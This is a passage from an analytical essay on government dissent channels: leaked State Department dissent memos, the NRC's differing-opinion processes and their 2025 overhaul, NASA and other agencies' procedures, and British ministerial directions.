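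A diplomat can find out some of this before she writes by asking whether the Secretary has publicly defended the policy, whether the White House has taken over the decision, and who will speak for her when the responsible bureau replies. She should also ask trusted colleagues in Washington whether the policy serves a purpose her embassy hasn't been told about. If the president has already made the decision, her chance of changing it is probably well below the average for dissent messages.

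Dissenters can be proved right without having influenced policy. Blood was proved right within nine months, but that did nothing for the people he had wanted to protect, and Kissinger had accepted his forecast without changing the policy. Boyatt's memo came to light only decades later. The junior officers who wrote the Cambodia message came closer to changing the decision than Blood or Boyatt did, though even now nobody can say that events settled the argument. An official who stays because she expects to be proved right may well be correct, but that shouldn't raise her estimate of what the channel can achieve while the policy is in force.

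## Leaked dissent memos: Syria, the travel ban, Afghanistan, Gaza and USAID

A dissent message that stays confidential puts little pressure on the leaders who receive it. Once it leaks, Congress, the courts and the public can press for the same change. Dissent messages have leaked in at least five major disputes since 2016. The leaks sometimes got dissenters more attention from senior officials, but there is no good evidence that any leak changed the policy.

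| Subject and date | Signers | What they wanted | How the message became public | What happened to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, June 2016 | 51 | Limited strikes on the Assad government to push it into peace talks | Officials let newspapers see copies | Obama never ordered the strikes |
| Travel ban, January 2017 | About 1,000 | An end to the ban on visitors from seven mainly Muslim countries | A draft leaked while staff were collecting signatures | Courts blocked the ban; a revised version survived |
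| Afghanistan, July 2021 | 23 | An earlier evacuation | The press reported it in August; members of Congress read it in 2023 | Kabul fell before the evacuation was complete |
| Gaza, 2023 and 2024 | About 100 on one of several messages | A ceasefire and public criticism of Israel | Reporters obtained copies | Military aid continued, apart from one delayed shipment of bombs |
| USAID, March 2025 | More than 700 | An end to the agency's dismantling and to the freeze on aid | Somebody gave it to reporters while staff were collecting signatures | USAID closed in July 2025 |

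The case for leaking is that leaders can ignore a private message without consequence. If the message becomes public, leaders may face hearings, lawsuits or bad press, and critics can say that the government's own experts agree with them. Leaks like those on Syria and the travel ban can widen political debate, but this changes policy only if the debate reaches someone who can overrule the leader or makes the leader want to change course.

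### Presidents who had already heard the argument

The Syria memo had a better chance than most of changing policy. According to TradeArabia's *US diplomats urge military strikes against Syria's Assad* (2016), the signers were mid- to high-level officers who advised on Syria, so the White House couldn't easily claim they didn't know the subject. The New York Times' *51 U.S. Diplomats Urge Strikes against Assad in Syria* quoted a draft that called for "a judicious use of stand-off and air weapons" to strengthen American diplomacy.

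Secretary of State John Kerry was already sympathetic. According to The New York Times, he had argued that Assad would keep bombing and starving Syrians unless some military pressure backed the negotiations. A confidential message to Kerry could therefore achieve little. The signers needed to persuade President Obama, and the newspaper took the speed of the leak as a sign that somebody wanted to reach him.

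Within days Kerry met for about half an hour with ten of the signers, according to DW's *Kerry meets diplomats who dissented with Obama on Syria* (2016), or eight, according to the New York Times. DW reported that Kerry had called the memo "very good", but several participants told the New York Times that he was careful never to agree with it explicitly. He seemed to imply that officials had already considered many of the signers' concerns and found them more complicated than they appeared.

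The Washington Times (2016) reported that other officials made it clear Obama was unlikely to change his policy, and he didn't. A commentator for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, pointed out that Obama had already rejected senior officials' advice to support the Syrian rebels, and guessed that most of the signers expected to fail and were acting on conscience. If so, some of them may have been content with the result, though it would not satisfy a diplomat who stays in order to change a policy.

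In April 2017 President Trump fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in response to a chemical attack that month. The memo probably had little to do with the strike. The signers had asked for something a little like it, but as a way to force Assad into negotiations, and Trump did not use it for that.

Dissenters over Gaza faced a similar problem. In November 2023, a month after the Hamas attack on Israel and the start of Israel's offensive, reporters obtained several dissent messages. One, signed by about 100 State Department and USAID staff, accused President Biden of spreading misinformation about the war. Secretary of State Antony Blinken wrote to staff that he knew some of them disagreed with the policy and that leaders were listening. Staff sent more messages in 2024, while the United States kept supplying weapons to Israel.

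Biden held back a shipment of heavy bombs in May 2024 because Israel was planning to attack the crowded city of Rafah. Dissenters could point to this as a small success, but it is hard to see what the memos added, because members of Biden's own party, allied governments and protesters had been pressing him for months.

Josh Paul, who worked in the State Department bureau that handles arms transfers, had resigned publicly in October 2023. His resignation didn't stop the shipments either, but he could now argue against them under his own name and no longer had any part in them.

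### What the courts did

Trump issued the travel ban on 27 January 2017. The dissenters argued that shutting out more than 200 million legitimate travellers to stop a few dangerous ones would not make the country safer, according to The Nation. Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, responded on 30 January that they "should either get with the program or they can go". The dissenters seem to have formally submitted their memo only the next day, so the leak led to a public rebuke before the Policy Planning Staff could start drafting a reply.

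Kerry told reporters that he respected the process and would study the Syria signers' views, according to NPR's *Dozens of U.S. Diplomats Call for Military Pressure on Syria's Assad Regime* (2016). The difference between his response and Spicer's probably has more to do with the leaders than with the leaks. Kerry half agreed with his dissenters, while Spicer was defending one of the new president's first major decisions.

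The travel ban did change. On 3 February a federal judge in Seattle suspended most of it, and an appeals court refused to restore it. In March Trump replaced it with an order that dropped Iraq from the list and exempted permanent residents and people who already had visas. Judges blocked much of that order too. In September he issued a third version, which the Supreme Court upheld in June 2018.

The dissent message probably contributed little to these revisions. The first lawsuits began within a day of the original order, before anyone had submitted the message. The people and states that sued had legal claims a judge could enforce, and a judge can't suspend an order merely because diplomats think it unwise. The message may still have helped the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the security case for the ban was weak.

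The same was true of USAID. Aid groups had sued the administration for withholding payments for work they had already done. On 5 March 2025, the day the press reported the dissent message, the Supreme Court refused to let the administration withhold the money, which was about $2 billion according to The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*. When a policy may be illegal, a lawsuit by someone it harms is likely to matter more than a diplomat's objection.

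### What Congress did

The USAID dissenters wrote very late. By the time their message leaked, the administration had decided to end nearly 5,800 of the 6,200 multi-year awards it had reviewed, worth $54 billion in total, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Diplomats in Dissent Cable to Rubio Protest USAID Dismantling*. They wanted the department to restore aid, resume vital programmes, halt the layoffs and follow the rules that protect federal employees.

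AFSA's *William R. Rivkin Award for Constructive Dissent by a Mid-Level Officer* (2025), which honours the ten authors, credits the message with prompting congressional inquiries and increasing scrutiny of the closure, but doesn't name any of the inquiries. Congress had the power to stop Trump, and some members may well have asked questions, but in July 2025 a majority voted to cancel about $8 billion in foreign aid funding at his request.

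Eric Burkett, who helped write the cable, told AFSA that he was proud to have objected "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". Andrea Capellán, who also helped write it, said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had publicly denied that the cable existed. Only her account supports this, and Rubio may have spoken in good faith before the cable arrived, since the text leaked while organisers were still collecting signatures. A USAID veteran quoted by Murphy (2025), in *AFSA Honors RIFed AID Staff for Constructive Dissent*, said that staff had expected budget cuts but also a dialogue, which they never got.

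Charles Rivkin, who presented the award, conceded that the cable might not have brought the change its authors sought. He argued that dissent can also serve "as a marker", a way to speak out and hold officials accountable (Rivkin 2025, *William R. Rivkin Award Presentation*). Such a record could help a later government rebuild the aid programmes, but it doesn't help people who need the aid now. It also isn't a reason to stay, since the authors could have published the same arguments after leaving.

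The Afghanistan cable became public too late to affect the policy. In July 2021, 23 diplomats in Kabul reportedly warned that the Afghan government could fall and recommended leaving sooner than Biden planned. Kabul fell on 15 August, and the press reported the cable a few days later.

The memos may have had some influence in private. Berndt and Holzer quote Blinken telling a Senate committee that year that he had "factored what I read and heard into my thinking and into my actions". The day after the diplomats sent their cable, the administration announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with Americans. The cable is unlikely to have prompted the flights that quickly, so leaders were probably already doing part of what it recommended.

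In 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee was investigating the withdrawal, and its chairman, Michael McCaul, threatened to hold Blinken in contempt for withholding the cable. Blinken eventually let members of the committee read it with the signers' names removed. The American Conservative's *Blinken's Breach of Faith* called this a betrayal, because the diplomats had never expected outsiders to see what they wrote.

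That objection is weaker for the 23 signers than for future dissenters. According to the article, the department's senior managers already knew who had signed, so the people who decide promotions learned nothing new when Congress was shown an unsigned text. But a diplomat who dissents in future might be less frank if she thinks a hostile committee could read her message two years later. She might also leave out a foreign official's private remarks, even if they are her best evidence.

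On the other hand, Congress can't judge whether leaders ignored good advice if it never sees the advice. The 2023 arrangement was better for oversight than the blend of memos Congress got instead of Boyatt's Cyprus dissent, because members could read what the diplomats had written. But McCaul was a Republican investigating a Democratic administration. A chairman from the president's own party would have had much less reason to threaten anyone with contempt, so a dissenter can't rely on Congress to ask for her message.

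### How mass signature turns advice into protest

Most dissenters used to write alone or in small groups. The Syria memo had 51 signatures, and The Nation ranked it the second-largest in the channel's history just after the travel-ban message set the record. In January 2021 more than 100 employees signed a message asking the department to denounce Trump's role in the attack on the Capitol, and a Washington Post columnist published it on Twitter, the National Security Archive reports. The USAID message had seven times as many signatures as the January 2021 message.

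An officer writing alone can base her argument on what she has seen at her post or read in classified reports. But a text for 1,000 people to sign has to rely on facts and principles that nearly all of them already accept. The dissenters against the 2017 travel ban appealed to nondiscrimination and fair play, principles the White House had heard from many other people that week. The Syria memo was closer to ordinary advice because its signers all worked on Syria.

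One objection might come from an eccentric, but 1,000 signatures in a few days show that many of the people who have to carry out a policy dislike it. This is useful for a Secretary to know, since unhappy staff may leave. But the signatures are much weaker evidence of whether the policy will fail, especially if most of the signers work on something else.

Numbers also make a leak very likely. Suppose each signer independently has just a 0.5% chance of passing the text to a reporter. The chance that at least one does so is

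1 − 0.995ⁿ,

where n is the number of signers. That comes to 2% for four signers, 23% for 51 and 97% for 700. The real risk is higher, because people who decide not to sign have also seen the text. Anyone who circulates a dissent to hundreds of colleagues should assume that it will become public, whether or not the other signers want it to.

Circulating a dissent memo widely weakens the dissenters' bargaining position. A small group might get a concession because leaders would rather settle a dispute quietly than read about it in the press, but only if leaders think the memo will stay secret once they give way. Nobody can promise that when 700 people have seen it. After a leak, leaders have already been embarrassed, and changing course may look like surrender to their own staff. Threatening publicity may therefore be more effective than publicity itself, though a diplomat who makes the threat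 openly risks punishment and the loss of her colleagues' trust.

Signing with many others should make reprisal harder, since no department can easily dismiss 1,000 diplomats at once, but recent cuts make this less reassuring. The American Conservative's *Why Does Trump Hate the State Department?* mentions 1,350 State Department layoffs in 2025, and USAID's staff lost their agency. There is no sign that the government chose these people because they had signed a dissent, but it was clearly willing to lose large numbers of them.

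The USAID dissenters tried to avoid sounding like opponents. "We dissent not out of opposition to the administration," they wrote, before arguing that the cuts would weaken America and help its rivals. This matches Holly Holzer's suggestion that dissenters show loyalty to the group. She also advises them to win allies through one-to-one conversations, which are slower than collecting signatures but let leaders change their minds without a public fight. USAID staff may not have had time for this, because the agency was collapsing within weeks.

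### The case for confidentiality

Berndt and Holzer argue that leaks undermine the channel and can turn it into "a political weapon" against dissenters or senior officials. On this view, leaders who expect to read a message in the press will treat it as an attack. They may show it to fewer people and have Policy Planning write a cautious reply that gives critics nothing to quote. Diplomats will stop sending frank messages. The State Department made a similar prediction about its staff when it refused one request for messages, saying that releasing them would make staff less willing to use the channel.

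Staff kept sending dissent messages after the leaks of 2016, 2017 and January 2021, contrary to the prediction that they would stop. About a dozen messages arrived in one year under Blinken, slightly more than the long-run average. His encouragement may have offset any fear of exposure, so this is only weak evidence that leaks do no harm.

Leaks could also change who writes without much changing the number of messages. An officer with a sensitive argument about a foreign leader may keep quiet, while colleagues who want to take a public stand may use the channel more readily. The messages would then become less useful to a Secretary. Because recent messages are secret, outsiders can't tell whether this has happened.

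Blinken said he read every message, and Kerry met with his dissenters after their memo leaked. Trump's officials have been much less receptive. *Why Does Trump Hate the State Department?* argues that a department that opposes the president may become irrelevant, and that nobody in his administration is listening. Leaks may have contributed to this, but hostility can precede them. Nixon, for example, was complaining about undisciplined diplomats before the channel existed. A president who distrusts the department may ignore its messages even if they stay secret.

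Leaking is older than some accounts suggest. Somebody leaked the Dhaka telegram in 1971, though The Nation describes leaking as a growing trend that began with Brady Kiesling, who resigned over the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The recent change is mainly in scale, since email lets organisers collect hundreds of names within a policy's first week.

No dissent message from 2026 appears to have become public by early October, even though the United States went to war with Iran that year. Diplomats may have sent some that stayed secret. Some diplomats may also have kept quiet because they were afraid, agreed with the war or expected nobody to listen.

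In March 2026 the Washington Post saw a leaked ordinary cable from the embassy in Jerusalem, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Israeli officials had told American diplomats that Iranian protesters would "get slaughtered" if they took to the streets, while Israel was publicly calling for an uprising. Readers could see the problem without trusting a diplomat's opinion of the war. A leak like this probably informs the public more than another signed dissent memo would, and it doesn't involve the dissent channel. But it also exposes a conversation with a foreign government, which could make that government less candid next time.

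### Objecting in the open

Some federal employees have published their dissent without first raising it confidentially. In June 2025, staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, published a declaration opposing grant cancellations and political interference in science. Later that month, employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published one accusing their leaders of ignoring scientific evidence. Hundreds of people signed each declaration, some anonymously. Neither agency had an equivalent of the Dissent Channel.

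An open declaration avoids some of the problems of a leaked memo. It breaks no promise of confidentiality, and everyone who signs knows the public will read it. Leaders can't deny that it exists, and if they reply publicly, readers can compare the reply with the argument. The staff who signed the USAID message got nearly as much publicity but had less control over it, because someone else chose when to release the text.

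The drawback is that people who sign a public letter aren't protected by a rule like the State Department's ban on penalising dissent messages. They have to rely on the First Amendment, which gives government employees only limited protection, and on whistleblower law if they are disclosing a danger. They also have no right to a reply. Diplomats face tighter restrictions, because they must now submit anything they want to publish on current foreign policy for review beforehand.

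## Technical agencies whose channels must reach a ruling

Unlike a diplomat who sends a dissent message, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, can get a written ruling with reasons. Until 2025, the engineer could also appeal it. The engineer is probably more likely than the diplomat to change something, though usually something smaller.

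### From objection to ruling

The NRC's main channel is the Differing Professional Opinion process, which dates from 1980. The steps below come from the rules in NRC (2023), which applied until the agency overhauled the process in 2025.

Suppose an engineer thinks the agency was wrong to accept a company's analysis of a reactor's cooling system. He should first raise this with his supervisor or the managers responsible. If that fails, he files a form that sets out the agency's position, his own, what could happen if the agency keeps its position, and what it should do instead. He also rates the issue's urgency, complexity and importance for safety as high, medium or low. If he wants to conceal his identity, a manager can file the form for him, though the agency can't guarantee his anonymity.

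A programme manager checks that the subject qualifies. The agency must already have settled its position, and the objection can't repeat an earlier one unless there is significant new information. The programme manager may also bring the engineer and the deciding official together to look for a quick agreement. If they reach one and the engineer withdraws his opinion, the case closes.

Otherwise a panel reviews the objection. In 2020, POGO described a minimum of three members, but the 2023 rules make three the normal number and allow fewer. One member should come from a list the engineer supplies. The chair normally comes from outside the office handling the case, and where possible, members should not have helped form the disputed position.

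The panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the engineer to agree to it. This makes it harder to answer a question he didn't ask. The State Department did that in 1974, when it responded to a report of illegal requests from Congress by defending its travel guidance. Once he agrees to the summary, the panel won't normally consider points he thinks of later. The panel then examines records, interviews staff and writes a report. It should ignore the engineer's motives and qualifications.

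The deciding official is normally the head of the office that issued the disputed document, and the panel's report doesn't bind him, so the NRC has a conflict of interest much like the State Department's. But he has to explain his decision in enough detail for an independent reader to follow it, and if he rejects the panel's findings, the engineer has a copy of them. The engineer must do any work that follows from the decision, even if he disagrees with it.

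Under the 2023 rules, an employee could appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, the agency's senior career official. Contractors could file an opinion but not an appeal. When the case closed, the engineer could ask the agency to publish the file, and managers decided how much to release.

| Step | Target in business days |
|---|---|
| Checking the submission | 10 |
| Looking for a quick agreement | 10 |
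| Setting up the panel | 10 |
| Panel's review and report | 75 |
| Decision | 30 |
| **Total before any appeal** | **135** |
| Appeal, including time to file it | up to 92 more |

A case that went through every stage on schedule would therefore take about 11 months. Many took longer. POGO found that most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days to decide, although the target was 120 days.

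One such case concerned debris that could block the pumps recirculating cooling water after an accident. On 6 October 2008, according to NRC records, a staff member filed an opinion about how the agency was closing this long-running safety issue, and the agency accepted it for review the same day. Four weeks later Eric Leeds, the director of the office that regulates reactors, named three members of a review panel (Leeds 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). The dissenter was evidently not satisfied with Leeds's eventual decision and appealed. In July 2009, nine months after the filing, Leeds sent the executive director a one-page statement of his views on the appeal, and the case still had no final ruling.

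The NRC (2010) released the file the following June in response to a Freedom of Information Act request, less than two years after the dissenter filed his opinion. Getting Thomas Boyatt's memo on Cyprus out of the State Department took more than 30 years and a lawsuit.

### Objecting while the document is still a draft

The Differing Professional Opinion process starts only after the agency has made a decision. In 2006 the NRC added a second route, the Non-Concurrence Process, for documents still in draft. According to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), this process generally begins when someone who helped write or review a document formally objects while it is circulating for approval. If the agency issues the document anyway, the objector can raise the same concern as a Differing Professional Opinion.

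From 2010 to 2018, staff used the Non-Concurrence Process almost 15 times a year and the older process a little over three times a year. The NRC had about 3,000 to 4,000 employees in those years, so together the two processes were used roughly once a year for every 200 employees. The State Department's rate was about once a year for every 2,800. This comparison makes the NRC look somewhat better than it should, because reviewing drafts is an ordinary part of an engineer's job, while a diplomat who dislikes a draft would probably just say so in a meeting.

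Staff may prefer the newer process because it requires less of everyone. Managers can also change a draft without admitting a mistake, whereas a successful opinion challenging a settled position means that an office signed off on an error.

### How often dissenters win

In its own assessment, the NRC (2014) counted 28 Differing Professional Opinions since 2004, of which it had decided 24. According to the NRC's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), a report to Congress, staff had submitted 63 opinions since 2008 and appealed in 25 of those cases, and only one appeal had led to a different outcome. Neither count shows how many dissenters won at the first stage, in whole or in part.

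As a rough upper limit, the first ruling satisfied 38 of the 63, or 60%, assuming that only dissatisfied people appeal. The true share is probably much lower, because some people who lose don't appeal and contractors could not. However, an engineer who withdraws his opinion after a quick agreement may have got what he wanted without anyone recording a win.

POGO found that it was not uncommon for the NRC's dissent processes to lead to changed or clarified policies. In a 2019 case it described, an employee objected to the agency's position on a reactor fuel issue and appealed after the agency rejected his opinion. The executive director then commended his critical thinking and told him that "several important changes have been made or will be made" to the agency's processes because of his dissent. The NRC also clarified its policies.

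This may be the one successful appeal in the NRC's count. If it isn't, the count leaves out appeals that failed on the main point but still improved how the agency works, and the 4% success rate is an underestimate. Either way, the dissenter got changes that the first ruling had denied him.

An NRC engineer who stays to object can therefore point to better precedents than a diplomat. But his objection may clarify a procedure without making a reactor safer, and dissenters the agency surveyed reported that their careers had suffered.

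The safety-valve account has some support even here. Harrison interviewed senior managers, staff and outsiders, including companies that run reactors and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group. They broadly agreed that the NRC would keep both processes even if neither ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. But Harrison also wrote that a process whose decisions people distrust will discourage them from speaking up again. An agency that wants engineers to keep reporting problems therefore can't rely for long on hearings that never change a decision.

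### NASA, the Energy Department and drug reviewers

NASA's process covers any substantive disagreement with a decision that an employee thinks is against the agency's interests. The two sides write a joint document that lists the facts they agree on, then each side's position and reasons. The responsible manager then decides the dispute. A dissenter who loses can appeal up the chain of command as far as the head of NASA, and at least two have done so.

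Two cases that a NASA safety manager helped with took between four and seven months. NASA usually puts the disputed decision on hold in the meantime, but managers can go ahead if they take responsibility for the risk. In an emergency, the two sides can present their arguments orally. NASA keeps no central record of disputes, so nobody can say how often dissenters win.

NASA also has an older and more limited system for reporting hazards, set up after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Staff mail their concerns to a contractor, who removes their names before passing the reports to safety officials. Staff had used the system at least 808 times by 2020, or almost 25 times a year. Anonymity is practical because investigators can inspect a hazard without knowing who reported it, whereas in NASA's newer process the dissenter has to help write the joint document.

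At the Food and Drug Administration's centre for reviewing drugs, staff first take a dispute up through management, much as at NASA. If it reaches the centre's director, a panel advises on it. Harrison reports that an official who rejects the recommendation must write a memo explaining why. The agency also has an ombudsman who is the contact point for disputes. Its survey results improved after it made differing opinions more visible.

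In 2005 the Energy Department copied parts of the NRC's process to handle technical concerns about safety, health and the environment. Its deciding official needs a senior official's approval to depart from the panel's recommendations, which is a stronger limit than the NRC's. The limit matters because the department can appoint a contractor's own manager to rule on a dispute inside that contractor's organisation.

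| | Who decides | Limit on rejecting a panel's advice | Where a dissenter can go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Nobody has to | No panel | Nowhere |
| NRC, 2023 rules | Usually the head of the office that took the disputed position | Must give reasons | Executive director or commissioners |
| Energy Department | A senior manager, sometimes a contractor's | Needs a senior official's approval | Department headquarters |
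| NASA | The responsible manager | No panel | Up to the head of NASA |
| Drug reviewers | Managers, then the centre's director | Must give reasons | The next level of management |

The entries for NASA, the Energy Department and the drug reviewers are based on accounts from 2018 and 2020, and those agencies may have changed their rules since.

### Why a panel can rule on reactors more easily than on foreign policy

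At the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. Lochbaum (2017) explains in *NRC's Decision Making* that the licence allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days with a single generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, because the repairs would take much longer. The NRC approved the requests, and agency staff filed Differing Professional Opinions against the approvals.

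A panel reviewing such a case can work from the limit set in the licence and the justification the owner must give for exceeding it, which other engineers can check. If the panel finds a mistake, the office that made it can normally correct it without asking the White House.

The advantage of a technical dispute is that experts can often narrow it down to a judgement, such as how much extra risk is acceptable over 62 days. Someone still has to make that judgement, and two engineers who agree on every calculation may disagree about it.

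Foreign policy disputes also involve questions of fact. In 1971, for example, Rogers and Kissinger doubted the Dhaka consulate's reports of atrocities. Three experienced officers from other bureaus could have examined those reports and given an opinion within weeks. They could not have ruled on how much the opening to China was worth, and Nixon would probably have kept his policy. But his officials would have found it harder to defend that policy by casting doubt on the killings.

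So the State Department could adopt the agreed summary and the panel for questions of fact, and leave the choice of policy to the Secretary. Diplomats would still lose most arguments in which the president knows the facts and wants something else, but they might do better where leaders have been misinformed.

### What speed and appeals are worth

A ruling is much less useful if it arrives after the event. The NRC's target of 135 business days is about 27 weeks, three times as long as the 62 days for which Palo Verde's owner wanted to run on one generator. On that timetable, the dissenters were unlikely to influence this request, though they could hope to influence the next one like it. Under the 2023 rules, officials were to act as appropriate on an opinion that seemed to involve an immediate danger, but that helps only if the officials agree that there is one.

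Putting a decision on hold, as NASA usually does, solves this problem but allows one mistaken employee to delay a project. Letting managers proceed at their own risk seems a reasonable compromise, because it leaves a record of who accepted the danger and an unsure manager may prefer to wait.

The NRC argues that appeals weren't worth the resources because 25 of them produced only one different outcome. They were worthwhile, however, if that one correction was worth more than the staff time spent on all 25. For an agency that regulates reactors, it easily could have been, but the NRC's report to Congress doesn't estimate either value.

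Counting reversals also misses how the possibility of appeal affects the first ruling. An official may take more care with a ruling if he knows his superior could ask him to defend it. The figures can't show whether a low reversal rate means that first rulings were nearly always sound or that executive directors were reluctant to overrule senior colleagues.

### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

Congress started the changes in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 by telling the NRC to consider how to keep each differing opinion's effect on schedules in proportion to its importance for safety. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wider reform of the agency. In July the NRC told Congress that its new process "eliminates appeals".

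Staff must now also raise a concern with managers under the agency's open-door policy before using either formal process. The 2023 rules explicitly did not require this. Harrison's interviewees in 2018 supported handling minor issues more quickly, but agreed that the agency should not further restrict entry to the formal processes.

An analysis tool then rates each issue. The agency transfers issues of high significance to other procedures, reviews those of medium significance further, and closes those of low significance with no further action. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency put a revised version into effect in March 2026 with even shorter deadlines:

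| | Before | July 2025 plan | March 2026 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Concurrence Process | 59 business days on average | 20 days | 11–15 business days |
| Differing Professional Opinion | Goal of 135 business days | 30 days | 11–21 business days |

Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the old processes had been slow and that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". Staff now work on a dispute full-time instead of fitting it around their other duties, and they first check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue. King said reviews would be as thorough as before. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that supports nuclear power, had also argued that differing views should not take up disproportionate resources.

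Full-time reviewers should save a good deal of time without making reviews less careful. But the evidence that the new deadlines are realistic comes from two trial runs, both non-concurrence cases, which averaged 7.5 business days. A panel used to have 75 business days to examine a Differing Professional Opinion, and it's hard to see how anyone could examine a complex one as thoroughly in 21.

The rating is a bigger concern, because dissenters often disagree with their managers about how serious an issue is. An engineer may believe a fault is dangerous while his managers think it's trivial. If the tool gives the fault a low rating, the agency closes his case without examining it further and he can't appeal, so the channel has become little more than a way for him to report the fault.

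The faster process could be an improvement for an engineer whose concern gets past the rating. If the dissenters at Palo Verde had filed promptly, a ruling within 21 business days could have come while the reactor was still running with one emergency generator.

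## Recorded objections in Britain, Germany and US intelligence

Most policy disputes never get a ruling like the ones the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues. Britain and Germany instead make whoever overrules an objector take responsibility for the decision, Britain when the dispute is about spending and Germany when an order may be unlawful. US intelligence agencies print objections in their joint reports, beside the conclusions they dispute.

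### How a British official makes a minister sign

Each British department has an accounting officer, normally its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the government's spending rulebook, sets four standards:

- Regularity: the spending has a legal basis and the approval of Parliament and the Treasury.
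- Propriety: it meets high standards of public conduct.
- Value for money: it compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing.
- Feasibility: the department can carry it out accurately and on time with the resources it has.

If a British minister wants to fund a scheme that her accounting officer thinks is a waste of money, he has to tell her so and look for a way to change the scheme so that it is good value. If he can't find one and she still wants to go ahead, he must ask her for a written direction, usually after talking to the Treasury. Once she gives it, he has to follow it "without further ado". He also sends the papers to two parliamentary committees and the head of Parliament's spending watchdog, and publishes them unless there is a public interest in secrecy. The minister, not the official, is then accountable for whether the money achieves its purpose, but her direction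 does not make unlawful spending lawful.

These standards don't cover the objection a diplomat is most likely to have, that a policy will damage relations with an ally. An accounting officer can't ask for a direction on that ground unless he can connect the damage to one of the four standards. More junior officials can't ask for a direction at all, so they have to persuade the accounting officer to ask.

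### What the count of directions leaves out

Directions are rare. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Prospect magazine counted 89 issued by ministers since 1990, including at least 14 about the pandemic. Most were on value for money. The usual rate was two or three a year, or about one every seven years for each of Britain's 17 main departments. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* reports that there were seven in 2018 and five in 2019, above the usual rate. In 2020 there were 19, the highest number ever, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank.

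Ministers went ahead in all these cases, because a direction is an order to proceed. When a minister backs down, there is no direction to publish. Durrant (2021), in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, wrote for the institute that ministers who hear such a warning "normally" choose another option, but he gave no figures. The National Audit Office said in *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* (2016) that the threat of a direction can prevent bad decisions, but that there is no way of knowing how systematically it does so. So directions may well be more influential than dissent messages, but nobody can calculate a success rate.

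The National Audit Office, the watchdog that receives the papers, doubted that officials were using the threat enough. Ministers never had to issue a direction for the health service's national IT programme or for a farm payments scheme, although both raised clear concerns about value for money. Accounting officers seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because people thought it damaged a civil servant's career. The auditors wanted officials to write more assessments of whether projects meet the four standards. The Treasury's rules now require an assessment, with a published summary, for each of the government's major projects, so an accounting officer can put some doubts on record without a confrontation.

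Some directions involve no disagreement about policy. In April 2025 the government took control of British Steel's blast furnaces within days to stop the owner closing them. Markson (2025) reports in *British Steel* that the accounting officer agreed with the decision but asked for a direction because he couldn't vouch for its value or feasibility at that speed. Fourteen of the 19 directions in 2020 concerned the pandemic. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that a permanent secretary wants a direction as "protection" for when a committee questions him.

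Recorded objections have sometimes helped outsiders challenge a decision later. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the senior official for overseas aid, objected to spending £234 million on the Pergau dam in Malaysia, which he thought uneconomic. Ministers overruled him. Parliament's auditors exposed the dispute, campaigners sued, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful. By then Britain had been paying for the dam for years.

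In 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the senior official at the Home Office, asked for a direction on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda. In PoliticsHome's *The relationship between ministers and the civil service can be bumpy*, Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government said Rycroft was saying there was no evidence that the policy was good value, not that it was a bad policy. The government continued with the policy until a new government scrapped it in 2024. By then it had cost about £700 million, and only four people had gone to Rwanda, all voluntarily.

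The government has published ministerial directions by default since 2011, unless they must stay confidential, according to its online collection, *Ministerial Directions*. Durrant notes that some still took many months to appear, including one on a London footbridge that was never built. HM Treasury told Parliament that the chairs of two committees see the confidential directions. When a member asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, Murray (2026) replied for the Treasury in *Ministerial Powers* that it does not publish that information.

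### The Foreign Office and Gaza

On 16 May 2025 more than 300 Foreign Office staff wrote to Foreign Secretary David Lammy about Gaza. They questioned continued arms sales to Israel and warned of British "complicity" in breaches of international law, according to the BBC's *Foreign Office staff told to consider resigning if they disagree over Gaza*. It was at least the fourth such letter since late 2023. Dunton (2025), in *Civil servants ‘can resign’ if they strongly oppose Gaza policy*, adds that staff had supported some of the new Labour government's steps.

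Oliver Robbins and Nick Dyer, the department's two most senior civil servants, replied on 29 May. They wrote that they wanted "healthy challenge", pointed to a special Challenge Board and regular listening sessions on the policy, and listed other ways to raise concerns. They added that for anyone who disagreed profoundly, the "ultimate recourse is to resign", which they called "an honourable course".

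This accurately described a British civil servant's position, and it is close to what the State Department tells applicants. But Robbins and Dyer also wrote that civil servants agree to deliver policy "within the limits imposed by the law", and the signers feared that the policy exceeded those limits. The BBC's account of the reply includes no answer to their legal argument. A former diplomat, quoted by Personnel Today, said the signers should have had "a reasoned reply from the foreign secretary". Robbins and Dyer's reply, like many from the Policy Planning Staff, dealt more with procedure than with the policy.

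Mark Smith, who resigned in 2024 over arms sales, told the BBC that he had tried every internal procedure and been "completely ignored". Lammy suspended about 30 of some 350 export licences in September 2024, two months after an earlier staff letter. The letter may have helped, but the government had just taken office and had its own legal reasons to review the licences.

A direction could not easily have settled the dispute. Robbins, as permanent secretary, was the one who could request it, but an export licence involves very little public spending. Staff also worried that those who carried out the policy could be liable in future court cases, and the reply gave them no way to pass that responsibility to the minister.

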